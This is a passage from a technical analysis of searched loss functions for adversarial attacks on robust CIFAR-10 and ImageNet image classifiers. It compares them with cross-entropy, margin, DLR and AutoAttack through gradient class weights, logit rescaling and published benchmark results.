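Without the exp, BS1 would be ten times $\sum_i r_i$. For a correctly classified image, $\sum_i r_i$ equals $1/p_y$, and the logarithm of that is cross-entropy. So only the exp distinguishes BS1 from a cross-entropy attack. Without the term $2\,\mathrm{softmax}(5z)$, BS2 would be a decreasing function of $p_y$, so it too would be the same attack as cross-entropy, at least until the image fools the model.

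### How each loss weights the wrong classes

The following calculation, which doesn't come from Xia and colleagues, leads to a hypothesis about what the extra parts do. Nobody seems to have tested the hypothesis directly.

Take a correctly classified image with true class $y$. If adding a constant to all logits leaves a loss unchanged, its partial derivatives with respect to the logits add up to zero. The derivative for $z_y$ is then minus the sum of the others, and the gradient becomes

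$$\nabla_x \ell_s = \sum_{c\neq y} a_c\,\big(\nabla_x z_c - \nabla_x z_y\big),\qquad a_c=\frac{\partial \ell_s}{\partial z_c}.$$

Each bracket is the direction that raises the score of class $c$ relative to that of the true class. The weights $a_c$ determine how much each wrong class counts. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the attack, so only their proportions matter.

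For cross-entropy the weights are the probabilities $p_c$, which are proportional to $r_c$. For BS1 they are proportional to $r_c\,e^{10 r_c}$. The margin loss puts all its weight on the runner-up. BS2 needs a few more steps. Write $s=\mathrm{softmax}(5z)$, $u=z+2s$ and $R_c=e^{u_c-u_y}$. Raising BS2 is the same as raising $\sum_{c\neq y} R_c$, and differentiating that gives

$$a_c = R_c + 10\,R_c s_c + 10\,s_c\sum_{k\neq y}R_k\,(s_y-s_k).$$

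Suppose there are four classes with logits 2, 1.5, 1 and 0, and the first is the true class. The values of $r$ for the wrong classes are 0.607, 0.368 and 0.135. Dividing these by their sum gives the cross-entropy weights 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. For BS1, $r\,e^{10r}$ is about 261, 14.6 and 0.5, and dividing by the sum gives shares of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.00. For BS2, the values of $s$ for the four classes are 0.918, 0.075, 0.006 and almost zero, and the values of $R$ are 0.112, 0.059 and 0.022. The resulting weights are 0.324, 0.073 and 0.022, or shares of 0.77, 0.18 and 0.05. The second column of the table gives the shares for all the losses. The third gives them for a model that makes the same decisions but has logits a tenth as large.

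| Loss | Logits 2, 1.5, 1, 0 | Logits 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.55, 0.33, 0.12 | 0.36, 0.34, 0.31 |
| BS3 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | 0.38, 0.34, 0.27 |
| BS2 | 0.77, 0.18, 0.05 | 0.47, 0.34, 0.19 |
| BS4 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.03 | 0.44, 0.35, 0.21 |
| BS5 | 0.79, 0.16, 0.05 | 0.43, 0.34, 0.23 |
| BS1 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.00 | 0.55, 0.33, 0.13 |
| Margin | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

All five searched losses lie between cross-entropy and the margin in both columns. DLR doesn't fit on this scale. Its weights before normalising are 1, −0.5 and 0, because its denominator rewards a large gap between the first and third classes. Part of its gradient therefore pushes the third class down relative to the true class, which doesn't help make it the top prediction.

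Different weights can reverse the direction in which an attack changes a pixel. Suppose brightening one pixel a little would bring the runner-up 1 unit closer to the true class, put the third class 2 units further behind, and leave the fourth where it is. For cross-entropy the weighted sum is 0.55 − 0.66, which is negative, so the attack darkens the pixel. For BS2 it is 0.77 − 0.35, which is positive, so the attack brightens the pixel, as it would with the margin loss. If the third class fell 5 units further behind instead of 2, the attack would darken the pixel with BS2 too, but would still brighten it with the margin loss.

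A compromise between cross-entropy and the margin loss might be a good idea. The class in second place on the clean image isn't always the easiest one to reach, and the margin loss gives the others no weight until one of them overtakes it. Cross-entropy gives weight to several classes, but part of each step goes toward classes the attack is unlikely to reach. Results on the Wong, Rice and Kolter model are consistent with this. Under PGD-100, cross-entropy and the margin loss leave almost the same accuracy, 46.01% and 45.96%, while the four searched losses with intermediate weights all leave less than 43.8%. BS1, the closest to the margin loss, leaves 44.17%. However, this is only one model, and the losses also differ in other ways.

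BS1 weights classes differently depending on how close they are to the leader, which a single example does not show. The slope of $\log(r\,e^{10r})$ against $\log r$ is $1+10r$. For classes far behind the leader, $r$ is close to 0 and the slope is close to 1, so BS1 weights them relative to one another just as cross-entropy does. For classes close to the leader, the slope approaches 11, so small differences in logits make large differences in weight, and BS1 behaves increasingly like the margin near the boundary.

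Adding a constant to all logits changes BS3 and BS5 because they contain $e^z$, so the formula with the brackets needs an extra term for the true class. In the first example, this term makes BS5 lower the true logit with 1.35 times the combined weight it puts on the wrong ones, which the table doesn't show because it lists only the wrong classes. The extra term is negligible for BS3 in that example, because $\mathrm{softmax}(e^z\cdot 2z)$ is almost exactly (1, 0, 0, 0) and hardly responds to small changes in the logits. BS3 is then effectively a constant minus about 0.19 times the true class's entry in $\mathrm{softmax}(2z)$, which for an attack is the same as cross-entropy with all logits doubled.

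The $e^z$ also makes these two formulas overflow in 32-bit arithmetic when logits are large. BS5 overflows once a logit exceeds about 89, and BS3 once a logit exceeds about 84. BS1, BS2 and BS4 don't have this problem.

### Cross-entropy with rescaled logits

If BS3 can amount to cross-entropy with doubled logits, plain cross-entropy with a well-chosen logit multiplier might do as well as the searched losses in general. Multiplying the logits by $k$ before the softmax makes the weights proportional to $r_c^k$ instead of $r_c$. As $k$ grows, the weights move from those of cross-entropy towards those of the margin loss. In the example with logits 2, 1.5, 1 and 0, they are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 for $k=2$, then 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 for $k=3$, and 0.92, 0.08 and 0.00 for $k=5$.

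No single $k$ reproduces BS2 exactly, because its ratio between the runner-up and the third class corresponds to $k\approx3$, while its ratio between the third and the fourth corresponds to $k\approx1.2$. Scaled cross-entropy is still the natural control for a searched loss, since it covers the same range with one tunable parameter. Testing five values of $k$ takes as much computation as testing BS1 to BS5. If a tuned $k$ did equally well under the same attack, the search would have found an indirect way of rescaling logits.

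Researchers have long known that the scale of the logits matters, although they mostly studied it as a source of failure. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, multiplied the logits of one robust model by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 and found that the strength of PGD changed markedly, although the model's decisions stayed the same. They replaced the logits with the cosines of the angles between the network's last features and the weight vectors of the classes, which don't depend on the scale. Cosines differ by at most 2, so on their own they would give all wrong classes nearly equal weights whenever the cosines are close together. Xu and colleagues multiplied them by a constant $s$ before the softmax. They describe $s$ as an aid to numerical stability, but it also sets the weights of the wrong classes, as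 $k$ does.

GAIRAT is a form of adversarial training that weights training images by how close they are to a class boundary. It looked robust under ordinary PGD, but proved weaker when the attack multiplied the logits by a tuned constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes this attack, which finds the constant α by a linear search and applies it while making the adversarial images. One version uses α = 10. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) repeated the attack on several defences with α at 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. As α rose, accuracy tended to fall for GAIRAT and a similar method called MAIL, but not necessarily for SOVR, the paper's own method. On one CIFAR-10 network, SOVR had the lowest accuracy of all the defences under this attack, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was lower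 still. A single multiplier therefore doesn't always find the worst case, and the best value differs between defences.

The closest thing to the missing control is a pair of papers that choose the multiplier afresh for each image at each step. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, take the gap Δ between the two highest logits and multiply all logits by $1/\Delta$, treating the multiplier as a constant when they compute the gradient. The top two logits are then always exactly 1 apart. They call the resulting loss MIFPE. In the worked example Δ is 0.5, so $k=2$. The later paper by Yu and colleagues replaces $1/\Delta$ with $t^*/\Delta$. For a correctly classified image, $t^*$ is the value that makes

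$$\frac{t}{\Delta}\,(1-p_y)$$

as large as possible, where $p_y$ is the true class's probability after rescaling. In the example this gives $t^*\approx1.1$ and $k\approx2.2$, with weights of 0.73, 0.24 and 0.03. A loss derived by hand from an argument about rounding errors thus ends up very near BS2, BS3 and BS4 here.

Both this rescaled loss, called T-MIFPE, and BS5 have been tested on the same four robust CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255. The table compares each loss with cross-entropy, using 100 steps of PGD and the setup from that loss's own paper.

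| Model | Cross-entropy → T-MIFPE (Yu and colleagues) | Gain | Cross-entropy → BS5 (Xia and colleagues) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon 2019 | 61.60% → 59.70% | 1.90 | 61.87% → 59.84% | 2.03 |
| Hendrycks 2019 | 57.07% → 55.09% | 1.98 | 57.25% → 55.17% | 2.08 |
| Rice 2020 | 56.85% → 53.66% | 3.19 | 57.01% → 53.83% | 3.18 |
| Wong 2020 | 45.75% → 43.57% | 2.18 | 46.01% → 43.67% | 2.34 |

T-MIFPE reaches lower accuracy than BS5 on all four models, by 0.08 to 0.17 points. But Yu and colleagues use momentum and a step size that shrinks over the run, and they state that they keep the most potent images found, so their cross-entropy attack is stronger too. BS5 improves more on cross-entropy run in the same setup, by 0.10 to 0.16 points on three models, and the two losses are level on the fourth. Neither comparison is controlled, and differences of 8 to 17 images out of 10,000 are too small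 to rank the two losses. Still, rescaled cross-entropy seems able to achieve nearly all of BS5's gain on these models. A fixed $k$ might do less well, because the multiplier here adapts to each image.

### Rounding errors or class weights

Both papers attribute the success of rescaling to floating-point arithmetic rather than to the weights of the classes. If rounding is the problem with cross-entropy, a searched loss helps because it happens to avoid small numbers, and more precise arithmetic should also help. Added precision would make no difference if the problem is the weights.

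Underflow, at least, does cause attacks to fail. Yu and Xu calculate that the gradient for a correctly classified image becomes exactly zero when Δ exceeds 16.64 in half precision, 103.28 in single precision or 744.44 in double precision. On a CIFAR-10 defence called neural level sets, Δ reaches the thousands. In the tests of Yu and colleagues, cross-entropy lowers that model's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.12%, whereas the margin loss lowers it to 40.07% and T-MIFPE to 40.12%. Searched losses may also fail on this model, because BS3 and BS5 would overflow unless all of its logits were below their limits, and BS1 and BS2 would lose their gradient to underflow much as cross-entropy does.

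Most robust models have gaps far below these thresholds. Yu and Xu found gaps of no more than 10 for a model trained with the TRADES method, and less than 1 for one trained with hypersphere embedding. For such models they blame rounding, which introduces small relative errors without reducing the gradient to zero. To test this, they held the rescaled gap $T = k\Delta$ fixed throughout an attack and repeated the attack for many values of $T$. In half precision, the attack is strongest near $T=1$, where they also calculate the smallest relative error for a two-class problem, and it gets weaker as $T$ moves away from this value in either direction.

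However, Yu and Xu also ran this experiment in single and double precision, and the results are hard to explain by rounding errors. The curves had a similar shape at all three precisions, apart from the point at which underflow ends the attack, and ordinary PGD gave almost the same accuracy each time. Rounding errors are trillions of times smaller in double precision than in half precision, so if they weakened the attack at moderate values of $T$, the curve should have flattened. Yu and Xu conclude only that higher precision isn't a practical remedy. Class weights would explain the similar curves more simply, since changing $T$ changes the weights at any precision. Choosing the multiplier by theory also gains very little. T-MIFPE improves on the fixed $T=1$ by at most 0.03 points on the four models in the table, and it is slightly worse on the two ImageNet models that Yu and colleagues tested.

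In a further experiment, Yu and Xu deliberately raised the multiplier $k$ until the lowest logits underflowed and dropped out of the gradient. The attack grew stronger as more logits took part, but the attacks with fewer logits also had a larger $k$, and with multipliers of that size nearly all the weight goes to the runner-up anyway. The improvement could therefore come from weighting more classes or from weighting them less steeply.

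Testing a two-class model would separate the two explanations. There is only one wrong class, so rescaling can't redistribute weight, and in exact arithmetic every $k$ gives the same sign-gradient attack. Any remaining effect of $k$ would have to be numerical. Yu and Xu calculated rounding errors for the two-class case, but the attacks they report were on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

### The authors' explanation from loss surfaces

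Xia and colleagues looked for the reason in the shape of the losses around individual images. They worked with the Wong, Rice and Kolter model. For a clean image $x$, they made one perturbed image with a handcrafted loss, $x'_{HC}$, and one with a searched loss, $x'_{BS}$. They then computed each loss at points of the form

$$x+\alpha\,(x'_{HC}-x)+\beta\,(x'_{BS}-x),\qquad 0\le\alpha,\beta\le1,$$

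with pixel values cut off at the ends of the valid range. This gives a surface over a square, with the clean image at one corner and the two perturbed images at the neighbouring corners. They drew it for the 0-1 loss, cross-entropy, the margin, BS3 and BS5.

They use these plots to suggest two reasons why searched losses do better. In one plot, cross-entropy is highest where the 0-1 loss is not, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy misses the maximum of the 0-1 loss. They conclude that searched losses agree better with the 0-1 loss locally. In another plot, a handcrafted loss agrees well with the 0-1 loss, but PGD-100 still fails to reach its maximum. They suggest that the searched loss is easier to maximize, and they describe BS3 and BS5 as smooth imitations of the steep 0-1 loss.

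The first reason can't explain an advantage over the margin loss, because Robey and colleagues' proof implies that a searched loss can beat it only by being easier to maximise. The reason is also doubtful for BS5, which doesn't contain the label. BS5 rises up to the boundary and can fall again beyond it, while the 0-1 loss stays at 1. Xia and colleagues seem to allow for this, since they limit the resemblance to the part of the BS5 surface that rises from the clean image. Because the two losses can differ beyond the boundary, a perfect maximiser of BS5 could stop at an image the model classifies correctly even if a misclassified one existed.

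The larger problem is that they plotted only images for which the model still labelled $x'_{HC}$ correctly and mislabelled $x'_{BS}$. In every plot, the handcrafted loss had already failed and the searched one had succeeded, so the surfaces predictably make the searched loss look better. The accuracies under cross-entropy and BS5 imply that at least 234 test images meet this condition for that pair of losses. There may also be images on which cross-entropy succeeds and BS5 fails, and plots of those could suggest the opposite explanation. A fairer study would use images drawn at random from both groups.

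The part of each square beyond the diagonal $\alpha+\beta=1$ can also include images that the threat model doesn't allow. Each of the two perturbations stays within ε, but their sum can change a pixel value by up to 2ε, and PGD tends to push many values to the limit.

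## The authors' own tests on unseen models and larger perturbations

Xia and colleagues tested BS1 to BS5 on seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models that they had not used in their searches. They call this the "black-box" setting, although the attacker has full access to each model.

Xia and colleagues scored candidates during the searches with PGD-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255. For the test, they ran each of the five formulas on seven models with both PGD-100 and APGD-100, at limits of 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255, which gave 210 adversarial accuracies. As baselines, they ran five handcrafted attacks on every model at every limit: cross-entropy and the margin loss with both algorithms, and DLR with APGD.

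### Results at the original limit

The table gives adversarial accuracies at 8/255. Wong 2020 is the Wong, Rice and Kolter model from the earlier sections.

| Model | Best of 5 handcrafted | BS3, APGD | BS5, APGD | Best of 10 searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon 2019 | 60.60% | 59.82% | 59.80% | 59.80% |
| Engstrom 2019 | 51.77% | 50.41% | 50.12% | 50.07% |
| Hendrycks 2019 | 56.39% | 55.13% | 55.17% | 55.13% |
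| Rice 2020 | 55.33% | 53.80% | 53.86% | 53.80% |
| Wang 2019 | 58.12% | 57.23% | 57.31% | 57.23% |
| Wong 2020 | 45.91% | 43.72% | 43.62% | 43.61% |
| Zhang 2020 | 54.50% | 53.72% | 53.73% | 53.72% |
| Average | 54.66% | 53.40% | 53.37% | 53.34% |

On Wong 2020, BS2 with APGD found 230 more errors among the 10,000 test images than the best handcrafted attack, APGD with cross-entropy. The smallest gain at this limit was 78 errors, on Zhang 2020. Across all three limits, Xia and colleagues report gains of 0.8 to 2.4 points for the best searched loss. The largest gain was on Rice 2020 at 12/255, where accuracy fell from 35.80% to 33.43%.

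These gains are unlikely to be due to chance in which test images were chosen. If two equally strong losses disagreed on 4% of 10,000 images, they would typically differ by about 20 errors, and even the lead of 78 is almost four times that.

The authors count only 3 of the 210 results as worse than the best handcrafted one. All three are on Engstrom 2019 at 12/255, where the best handcrafted attack left 29.43% accuracy and the three searched ones left 29.50%, 29.54% and 29.55%, a difference of 7 to 12 images. That handcrafted attack used APGD, but two of the three searched attacks used PGD, for which the best handcrafted result was 29.62%. Among attacks using the same algorithm, only BS1 with APGD did worse than the best handcrafted one, by 7 images.

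The 210 comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests, though, because they all use the same 10,000 images, each model appears at three perturbation limits, and the formulas behave much alike. On Carmon 2019 at 8/255, for instance, the results for all ten searched losses lie within 18 images of each other. It is safer to treat the test as seven trials, one per model, and the searched losses won all seven. If a searched loss were as likely to lose as to win on a new model, the chance of seven wins in a row would be 1 in 128.

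### Best of ten against best of five

Xia and colleagues calculate the reported gains by comparing the best of ten searched attacks with the best of five handcrafted ones, and they picked both on the test images they used to measure the gains. A low figure is more likely to occur by chance in ten attempts than in five. Also, someone who wants to run only one attack on a new model has to choose the loss beforehand.

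A stricter test uses the same searched loss for all seven models and still compares it with the best of five handcrafted losses for each model and perturbation limit. The table shows the average gain in percentage points, using APGD for the searched losses.

| Loss | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BS1 | 1.06 | 1.27 | 1.09 |
| BS2 | 1.25 | 1.59 | 1.57 |
| BS3 | 1.26 | 1.48 | 1.31 |
| BS4 | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
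| BS5 | 1.29 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Best of ten | 1.32 | 1.66 | 1.63 |

Choosing the best of the five losses after seeing the results adds very little. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the best loss beats BS3 by 0.07 points and BS5 by 0.04. Even BS1, the weakest of the five, would have kept about 80% of the gain at that limit and two thirds of it at 12/255.

This comparison favors the handcrafted losses, because the best one was chosen for each model after the results were known, while BS5 stayed fixed. If the handcrafted loss is also fixed, as the margin loss with APGD, BS5's average gain rises to 1.38 points at 8/255, 1.91 at 10/255 and 2.17 at 12/255. The margin loss was the best handcrafted loss on five of the seven models at 8/255, but cross-entropy was the best on four of them at 12/255. A tester who relies on handcrafted losses would therefore have to run both, whereas BS5 beat both on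 every model at every limit.

Both comparisons use the average accuracy under each attack separately. A careful tester would run several attacks and count an image as an error if any of them succeeds, which gives a lower accuracy than the best single attack. Different losses fail on different images, so combining the five handcrafted attacks would narrow the gap to a single searched loss, though I can't tell from the published averages by how much.

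Xia and colleagues rank BS5, BS3 and BS2 as the top three. That order matches the averages at 8/255, but the three differ there by at most 4 images, which is too few to rank them reliably. At the two larger limits, BS3 drops to fourth. BS5 has the highest average at all three limits, so it is the natural choice for anyone who wants only one formula, although it leads BS2 by only 2 to 4 images.

### Larger limits, more steps and another step-size rule

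BS5's average gain over the best handcrafted attack rose from 1.29 points at 8/255, the limit used in the search, to about 1.6 at both 10/255 and 12/255. The gain grew faster in relative terms, because fewer images stay correctly classified at larger limits. Of the images that the best handcrafted attack left correctly classified, BS5 broke a net 2.4% at 8/255, 3.6% at 10/255 and 4.6% at 12/255.

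On two models, by contrast, the gain of the best searched loss fell as the perturbation limit rose from 8/255 to 12/255. It fell from 1.70 to 0.87 points on Engstrom 2019 and from 2.30 to 1.42 on Wong 2020. Cross-entropy was the best handcrafted loss on both models at every limit, and it becomes a stronger competitor as the limit grows. With APGD on Wong 2020, it beat the margin loss by 0.04 points at 8/255, 0.64 at 10/255 and 1.50 at 12/255. Cross-entropy improved relative to the margin loss on all seven models. On Carmon 2019, it trailed the margin loss by 1.21 points at 8/255 and led by 0.08 at 12/255.

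The class weights from the previous section may explain this. With a small limit, the runner-up is often the only class the attack can reach, so it helps to put all the weight on it, as the margin loss does. A larger limit brings more classes within reach, which a loss that spreads its weight can exploit. This would also explain why BS1, the searched loss closest to the margin, falls further behind BS5 as the limit grows. It doesn't explain why BS3 also falls behind, since BS3 was the closest of the five to cross-entropy in the worked example, so other differences between the formulas must matter too.

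Changing the attack algorithm hardly affected BS5's gain. At 8/255, its average gain over the best handcrafted loss run with the same algorithm was 1.31 points with PGD-100 and 1.29 with APGD-100. The search found the formulas using attacks of only 10 steps, so it apparently doesn't need to run candidates at full length to find losses that work at 100 steps. It is not known whether any of the gain remains after 1,000 steps.

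### Conditions the test leaves out

All seven models classify CIFAR-10 and all the attacks use the L∞ norm, so the test does not vary the dataset or the norm. It also includes no perturbation limit below 8/255. The networks are also closely related. According to the leaderboard on RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, all seven are residual networks, a family of convolutional networks with shortcut connections between layers. They range from ResNet-18 (Wong 2020) to the much larger WideResNet-34-20 (Rice 2020). Their training varies more, since three of the seven used data beyond CIFAR-10's own training set.

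Xia and colleagues don't say which search model each formula came from. Their ten search models included some for CIFAR-100, and if BS5 came from one of those, its results here would also be evidence of transfer from one dataset to another. Readers also can't check whether any of the seven models closely resembles the one BS5 came from. If one does, success on it would be weaker evidence that BS5 works on other models.

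The absence of undefended models matters little at these perturbation limits. RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255, so a better loss could not reduce its accuracy further. Comparing losses on such a network would require a far smaller limit.

More seriously, the test includes no defences on which standard attacks fail badly. For a model trained with feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training, Croce and Hein report 64.42% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 36.64% under the whole of AutoAttack, a gap of almost 28 points. The same gap is between 2.3 and 5.5 points on the seven test models, so ordinary gradient attacks already work fairly well on them. Consistent with this, DLR was weaker than the margin loss on all seven at every perturbation limit, although it had the better average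 in Croce and Hein's larger comparison, which included harder cases. The test therefore doesn't indicate whether searched losses share DLR's main strength, which is that it rarely fails badly.

### How the searched losses compare with AutoAttack

The five baselines are single attacks, not the AutoAttack ensemble. RobustBench lists AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255 for the same seven models. The last two columns show how many points weaker each single attack is than AutoAttack.

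| Model | AutoAttack | Best handcrafted | Best searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon 2019 | 59.53% | +1.07 | +0.27 |
| Engstrom 2019 | 49.25% | +2.52 | +0.82 |
| Hendrycks 2019 | 54.92% | +1.47 | +0.21 |
| Rice 2020 | 53.42% | +1.91 | +0.38 |
| Wang 2019 | 56.29% | +1.83 | +0.94 |
| Wong 2020 | 43.21% | +2.70 | +0.40 |
| Zhang 2020 | 53.51% | +0.99 | +0.21 |
| Average | 52.88% | +1.78 | +0.46 |

The figures come from different groups but should be comparable. The clean accuracies agree to two decimals on all seven models. Croce and Hein also attacked five of these models with a single run of APGD and cross-entropy, and their results differ from those of Xia and colleagues by at most 0.11 points.

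AutoAttack is stronger on every model, by 0.21 to 0.94 points. The best searched loss closes about three quarters of the gap between the best handcrafted baseline and AutoAttack. BS5 with APGD, fixed in advance, closes 72% of it with 100 gradient steps per image, whereas AutoAttack's settings allow 1,000 APGD steps, 900 FAB steps and 5,000 Square Attack queries.

Nearly all of AutoAttack's advantage on these models comes from a single handcrafted loss, the targeted version of DLR. For a chosen wrong class t, it is

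$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12\,(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}.$$

Raising the targeted DLR loss pushes the logit of the target class t above that of the true class. If the logits are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0 and the first class is the true one, the loss is −0.33 when the target is the second class and −0.67 when it is the third. AutoAttack runs APGD with this loss nine times, each with a different target. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the nine runs cover every wrong class.

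The next table compares three attacks on the five models for which Croce and Hein report the components separately. Their untargeted attacks used five restarts of 100 steps each, and the column for these attacks shows the best result among the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses.

| Model | Best untargeted handcrafted, 500 steps | BS5, 100 steps | Targeted DLR, 900 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon 2019 | 60.48% | 59.80% | 59.54% |
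| Engstrom 2019 | 51.52% | 50.12% | 49.32% |
| Hendrycks 2019 | 56.20% | 55.17% | 54.94% |
| Rice 2020 | 55.07% | 53.86% | 53.43% |
| Wong 2020 | 45.60% | 43.62% | 43.22% |

With extra restarts and five times the steps, the untargeted handcrafted losses still trail BS5 by 0.7 to 2.0 points. Targeted DLR, however, beats BS5 on all five models, and on its own it comes within 0.07 points of the full AutoAttack.

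So handcrafted losses can find more errors than the searched ones if the attack targets each wrong class in turn. This fits the idea that an untargeted loss has to split the attack among the wrong classes. A searched loss may split it better than cross-entropy or the margin does, while nine targeted runs avoid the split. The main advantage of the searched losses on these models is then that they get most of the way to the targeted result with a ninth of the steps.

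*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier paper by the group behind AutoLoss-AR, evaluated CIFAR-10 models with 22 losses: cross-entropy, the margin, and a targeted version of each for all ten classes. The five baselines in the AutoLoss-AR test include none of these targeted losses. Adding them would have made the handcrafted baselines much stronger, but would also have required more compute.

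A comparison with equal compute would give the searched losses 900 steps as well, for example by running all five formulas with restarts and counting an image as an error if any run succeeds. Xia and colleagues report only each formula's accuracy separately. We also can't tell from the reported averages whether BS5 fools the models on some images where AutoAttack fails. If it does, adding BS5 to AutoAttack would give a more accurate estimate of robustness, even though BS5 is the weaker attack on its own.

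## Re-use by another group on newer models and ImageNet

The evidence so far on BS1 to BS5 comes from the people who found them and covers seven CIFAR-10 models. Guo and colleagues, who work at other universities, reused BS1 to BS4 unchanged in MOS-Attack, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. MOS-Attack raises eight losses at once, but the group also ran each loss on its own for comparison. These single-loss runs are better evidence on whether the losses transfer, because only the loss differs between them.

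The other four losses are handcrafted: cross-entropy, the margin, DLR and boosted cross-entropy. Boosted cross-entropy adds a term that grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. Guo and colleagues left out BS5, which had the best average in the 2021 test, and gave no reason.

### How MOS-Attack combines losses

MOS-Attack perturbs K copies of the same image and scores them as a set. For each loss, it takes the highest value among the copies, and the set's score is the lowest of these values. For example, with two losses and two copies, suppose copy A scores 3 on loss 1 and 0 on loss 2, and copy B scores 0 on loss 1 and 2 on loss 2. The highest values are 3 for loss 1 and 2 for loss 2, so the set scores 2, and this score rises only if a copy scores above 2 on loss 2. The objective therefore rewards a set in which every loss is high on at least one copy. With K = 1, the single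 copy has to raise all the losses.

The exact maximum and minimum make the attack oscillate when the leading copy or loss changes, so Guo and colleagues use smooth approximations. With $f_i(\delta_k)$ for the value of loss i on copy k, the attack maximises

$$g(\Delta) = -\mu\log\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_i(\delta_k)/\mu}\Big)^{-1}.$$

A smaller μ brings this closer to the exact score. APGD then updates all the copies together, with its usual step-size rule.

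In the gradient of g, loss i has weight $(1/S_i) / \sum_j (1/S_j)$, where $S_i$ is the inner sum for loss i and j runs over all losses. In the example with two copies and μ = 1, loss 2 gets 72% of the weight because its inner sum is smaller.

This makes the attack sensitive to the scale of each loss. BS1 is never below 22,000, while the other losses are usually single digits, so for any moderate μ the weight of BS1 rounds to zero in floating point. Unless the code rescales BS1, the eight-loss attack effectively uses seven. For one copy with the logits 2, 1.5, 1 and 0 from the earlier gradient example, and again with μ = 1, the margin and DLR losses together get 55% of the weight, BS2 to BS4 get 31%, and the two cross-entropy losses get 14%. The success of the combined attack is therefore weak evidence about any single formula in it.

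### Each loss on its own

Guo and colleagues attacked 17 models from RobustBench. For the 12 CIFAR-10 models, they used 10,000 test images and an L∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. For the five ImageNet models, they used 5,000 images and a limit of 4/255. Every attack took 50 steps. They report the attack success rate, which is 100% minus adversarial accuracy, so a higher figure here means a stronger attack.

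Unlike any model in the 2021 test, the ImageNet models have a thousand classes instead of ten, and the perturbation limit is half as large. Wang's CIFAR-10 network dates from 2023, after the searches, so it can't have been used in them. The test doesn't broaden the range of architectures much, however, since all 17 models are adversarially trained convolutional networks and none is a transformer.

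When Guo and colleagues ran each loss alone with APGD, one of the searched losses had the highest success rate on each of the 17 models. On CIFAR-10, BS3 was best on eight models, BS2 on three and BS1 on one. On ImageNet, BS2 was best on four and BS4 on one.

They name the winning loss but don't publish the rates of the other seven, so their results don't show how far the handcrafted losses fell behind. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) fill part of this gap in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*. They attacked 16 of the same 17 models with APGD and the margin loss, using the same limits but 100 steps. The table combines success rates from the two papers, in percent, for one run per loss.

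| Model | Cross-entropy, 50 steps | Margin, 100 steps | APGD-All, 50 steps | Best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Rade, ResNet-18 (generated data) | 39.17 | 42.33 | 42.78 | BS3 |
| Rade, ResNet-18 (extra data) | 38.55 | 41.51 | 42.21 | BS3 |
| Sehwag, ResNet-18 | 41.57 | 43.62 | 44.16 | BS3 |
| Chen, ResNet-50 | 45.80 | 47.95 | 48.04 | BS1 |
| Gowal 2020, WideResNet-28-10 | 34.31 | 36.33 | 36.96 | BS3 |
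| Wang 2023, WideResNet-28-10 | 29.72 | – | 32.44 | BS3 |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-28-10 | 35.97 | 38.29 | 39.05 | BS3 |
| Sehwag, WideResNet-34-10 | 36.85 | 39.32 | 39.36 | BS2 |
| Rade, WideResNet-34-10 | 34.29 | 36.30 | 36.97 | BS3 |
| Gowal 2021, WideResNet-70-16 | 31.43 | 32.25 | 33.50 | BS2 |
| Gowal 2020, WideResNet-70-16 | 31.89 | 33.24 | 33.94 | BS2 |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16 | 30.45 | 32.28 | 33.06 | BS3 |
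| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| Salman, ResNet-18 | 70.60 | 72.80 | 74.38 | BS2 |
| Salman, ResNet-50 | 61.38 | 62.72 | 64.92 | BS4 |
| Wong, ResNet-50 | 70.28 | 71.58 | 73.20 | BS2 |
| Engstrom, ResNet-50 | 67.62 | 67.74 | 70.12 | BS2 |
| Salman, WideResNet-50-2 | 59.02 | 58.88 | 61.26 | BS2 |

The meaning of the APGD-All column is not entirely clear. Guo and colleagues say that it aggregates the best outcomes of the eight attacks. This could be the success rate of the best single loss, or the union, which counts an image as an error if any of the eight attacks fools the model. For CIFAR-10 they also ran an explicit union of all eight losses with five restarts each, and it beats APGD-All by 0.24 points on average. Going from one to five restarts with cross-entropy alone adds 0.17 points. A union of eight losses should gain less from restarts than a single loss does, so the larger difference suggests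 that APGD-All is the best single loss. If it is the union, the gains in the table are somewhat overstated, but the last column still shows the best single loss.

APGD-All beats the margin loss on all 16 models, with half the steps. The average gain is 0.60 points on the newer CIFAR-10 models and 2.03 on ImageNet, so the losses carried over to ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, the gain is less than half the 1.38 points by which BS5 beat the margin loss on the seven older models. Most of the newer models leave little room to improve on the margin loss. Excluding Sehwag's two networks, for which the two papers' figures may not be comparable, the margin loss falls an average of 0.9 points short of the union of all forty runs. APGD-All closes about three quarters of that gap. On Chen's network, it beats the margin loss by only 9 images. The best searched loss on that network is BS1, the one closest to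 the margin in the gradient analysis.

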